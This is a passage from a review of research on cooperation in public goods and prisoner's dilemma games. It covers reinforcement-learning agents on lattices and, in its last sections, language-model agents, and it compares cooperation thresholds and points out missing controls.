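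The comparison with copying also depends on how the copiers count their payoffs. These copiers counted only the game in their focal group. When copiers add up all five games, cooperation survives from about r = 3.74, much closer to the learners' threshold. When players could abstain for an income of 1, the learners' threshold fell to r = 2.02, almost the same as the value of 2 that Szabó and Hauert found for copiers. Neither kind of player could do much better, because below r = 2 even full cooperation yields less than abstaining.

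Learning can also produce clusters that bring no benefit. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) let 448 cooperators and 192 defectors learn where to move on a ring of 64 patches. No player could change type. When only the cooperators learned, they gathered where the shared resource was most abundant, but total welfare was 20 per cent lower than with random movement. Losses from crowding more than doubled, while the benefit from the resource barely changed.

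### Neural networks on the lattice

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a neural network that gives the probability of each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected, but limits how far a single update can change the network. In 2025 Zhaoqilin Yang and co-workers published three studies that applied PPO to 200 × 200 lattices, with groups of five and each player's payoff summed over the five groups it belongs to.

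In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave all players a shared network that took as inputs the player's current action, the number of contributors in its focal group and the share of contributors on the whole lattice. In 50 runs at each value of r, everyone ended up defecting below r = 5, and all or nearly all players contributed above it. Adding a second network that evaluated the whole lattice during training made the results less variable but didn't change the threshold. Among copiers on the same lattice, contributors survived from r = 3.7.

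The lattice therefore did not appear to help these learners cooperate. Cooperation took over at the value of r where a player's share of the return on their own contribution first matches the amount they put in. One would expect the same threshold in randomly drawn groups, although the study has no well-mixed control. Looking ahead was not enough to lower the threshold, since these players gave the future even more weight (γ = 0.99) than the Q-learners did.

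Cooperators may also appear below r = 5 for reasons other than protection. Some did when Yang and colleagues strengthened the part of training that encourages random exploration. Their Q-learners also cooperated to some extent at low r, but never more than 60 per cent of them, even at r = 6, where contributing earns a player more than defecting in every round. If many players still defect when doing so lowers their payoff, some of the cooperation at low r may also come from poor learning.

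### Rewards and training that favour cooperation

All three studies also report cooperation below r = 5 under modified methods. *MAPPO-LCR* added a bonus of 0.75 to a player's reward for each contributor in its focal group, including the player itself. With this bonus, everyone contributed at r = 4.4 and above, and everyone defected at 4.3 and below. Yang and colleagues describe the bonus as feedback about cooperation in the neighbourhood. However, a player controls only its own part of the bonus, so contributing changes its immediate reward by r − 5 + 0.75, which is positive above r = 4.25. A flat bonus of 0.75 for every contributor should have much the same effect. The snapshots also show no clusters.

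*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixed each player's own payoff with a team reward. Contributors received their focal group's payoff as the team reward, and defectors received nothing. If the two parts count equally and all four neighbours contribute, contributing changes the player's own payoff by r − 5 and its team reward by r − 1, so it raises the player's combined reward when r is above 3. With two contributing neighbours, r must be above 3.75. In the simulations, cooperation took over in some runs from about r = 3.2 and in nearly all of them from 3.6, as one would expect from the change in reward alone.

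The third method left the reward unchanged. In *PPO-ACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the network at r = 5 for 1,000 rounds, then lowered r and reset the players' actions but kept the network. Each run ended with nearly everyone cooperating or nearly everyone defecting. Cooperation prevailed in about 62 per cent of runs at r = 3.0, 40 per cent at 3.2 and 78 per cent at 4.0, while plain PPO led to defection at all three values. A network that has learned to almost always contribute will rarely try defecting, so it may take a long time to learn that defecting earns a higher reward. The cooperation would then result from the earlier training rather than from the lattice.

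| Method | Lattice | Reward | Cooperation takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Zheng and colleagues) | 100 × 100 | own payoff, focal group | r ≈ 3.29 |
| Plain PPO | 200 × 200 | own payoff, five groups | r = 5 |
| PPO with a second network and neighbourhood bonus | 200 × 200 | own payoff plus bonus | r = 4.4 |
| PPO with team reward | 200 × 200 | own payoff mixed with team reward | r ≈ 3.2 to 3.6 |
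| PPO with training at r = 5 first | 200 × 200 | own payoff, five groups | some runs at r = 3.0, all from 4.9 |

None of these studies includes a well-mixed control. Only the Q-learning result shows cooperation well below r = G without a special reward or curriculum, and the cooperators there did not cluster.

### Larger groups and more neighbours

No study appears to have tested learning players in large groups on a lattice. The studies in the table all use groups of five, as does the later *LMFPPO-UBP*, which adds punishment.

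Zheng and colleagues' design would probably work badly in large groups. Their players know only whether contributors outnumber defectors, so a contribution can influence a neighbour's next decision only if it changes that comparison. If 30 per cent of the other players contribute at random, a contribution changes the comparison 63 per cent of the time when each player has four neighbours, but almost never when each has 300. Contributing would then have almost no effect on later behaviour, and the threshold should return to r = G. Players who observed the exact number of contributors might do better.

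The nearest available test, in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026), varies the number of neighbours in a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma. Learners on a 50 × 50 lattice had between 1 and 12 neighbours. Cooperation was most common with three neighbours and declined with more. Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to too much information. A player has eight estimates to learn with three neighbours and 26 with 12. With 12 neighbours, players typically went back to defecting after one round of cooperation.

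But the payoffs were averages over all neighbours, so a cooperator with more neighbours gave each of them less. Cooperating always lowered the cooperator's own payoff by 0.1 and raised its neighbours' payoffs by 1.1 in total. The comparison is therefore like increasing group size at constant r, and doesn't show what would happen at constant r/G. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) reports the opposite effect in a different model, where more connections favoured cooperation.

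Spatial structure affects cooperation among learners in some models. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a study of the prisoner's dilemma in which spatial reciprocity appeared only when players interacted and learned within overlapping local neighbourhoods. They also describe a public goods game on a network whose links join whole groups, in which cooperation jumped twice as r/G increased. Cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard-like pattern, nearly the opposite of clusters. This pattern helped the first jump and hindered the second.

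### Satisfaction and perception

Simpler learners repeat an action more often if it earned more than a fixed aspiration level and less often if it earned less. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) found that networks did not promote cooperation under this rule. Cooperation rose with the aspiration level, because players with higher aspirations were less likely to stay in mutual defection. The study also found no benefit from networks when players chose the best reply to their neighbours' actions, since the best reply is the same whatever the neighbours do.

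*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) compared learners on fixed networks with learners on shuffled ones, a control that the lattice studies of public goods lack. Zheng and colleagues cite it for reproducing the failure of networks to support cooperation.

Group size could still matter a great deal to players who respond to satisfaction. With an aspiration of 1 and a per-capita return of 0.6, a defector is satisfied once two other members contribute, since it then earns 1.2. Two contributors are half of the other members in a group of five but fewer than 1 per cent in a group of 301. If r/G and the aspiration are held constant, defectors in large groups would have little reason to change.

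*Perceptual Rationality* instead models players who each have their own perception of what contributing costs and what it returns. A player contributes if the perceived return is higher than the perceived cost, regardless of what the other members do. A player with accurate perceptions would contribute only when r > G, but perceptions can be wrong, and they evolve. Position on a lattice could then affect cooperation only by affecting which perceptions spread.

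In a second version, players also consider their group's average perception. Suppose a player believes contributing loses 0.2, while the group believes on average that it gains 0.4. If the player weights both equally, it expects a gain of 0.1 and contributes. Group size could matter here, because each member's belief has less effect on the average in a larger group.

### Language models as players

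Language models can play from written instructions, without training on the game. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the prisoner's dilemma experiment that had placed 625 people on a lattice, replacing each person with a language model. They also repeated the experiment on its second network, where players had unequal numbers of neighbours, and the controls that rewired the links every round. Each prompt listed the neighbours' previous choices and payoffs. The table gives average cooperation.

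| Network | Models, fixed | Models, rewired | People, fixed | People, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, four neighbours | 29.1% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | 31.4% | 36.1% | 40.5% | 32.2% |

Models with fixed neighbours cooperated more on the lattice but less on the unequal network, so these results don't show that fixed neighbours increase cooperation in general. The researchers chose this model from nine because its cooperation rate on the lattice was closest to that of people, and the others cooperated at very different rates.

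Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played on networks they could rewire. Cooperation was 65 per cent with a neutral prompt, 93 per cent when the prompt told agents to maximise society's wealth, and 89 per cent when it told them to maximise their own. The study calls this a public goods game, but contributors got nothing back from their own contributions, as in the donation game. Overall cooperation was highest on random networks, but these also started with the fewest links, so the random structure may not be the cause.

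Strategies written by language models have been tested in large groups, but not on a lattice. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for a repeated public goods game, with instructions to be either collective or selfish. They tested the strategies in groups of 4 to 256. They also simulated 512 users who met in random groups and tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low, while groups of four did better. But r was 2 throughout, so the per-capita return, r/G, fell from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. The study did not test whether larger groups would also do worse at constant r/G.
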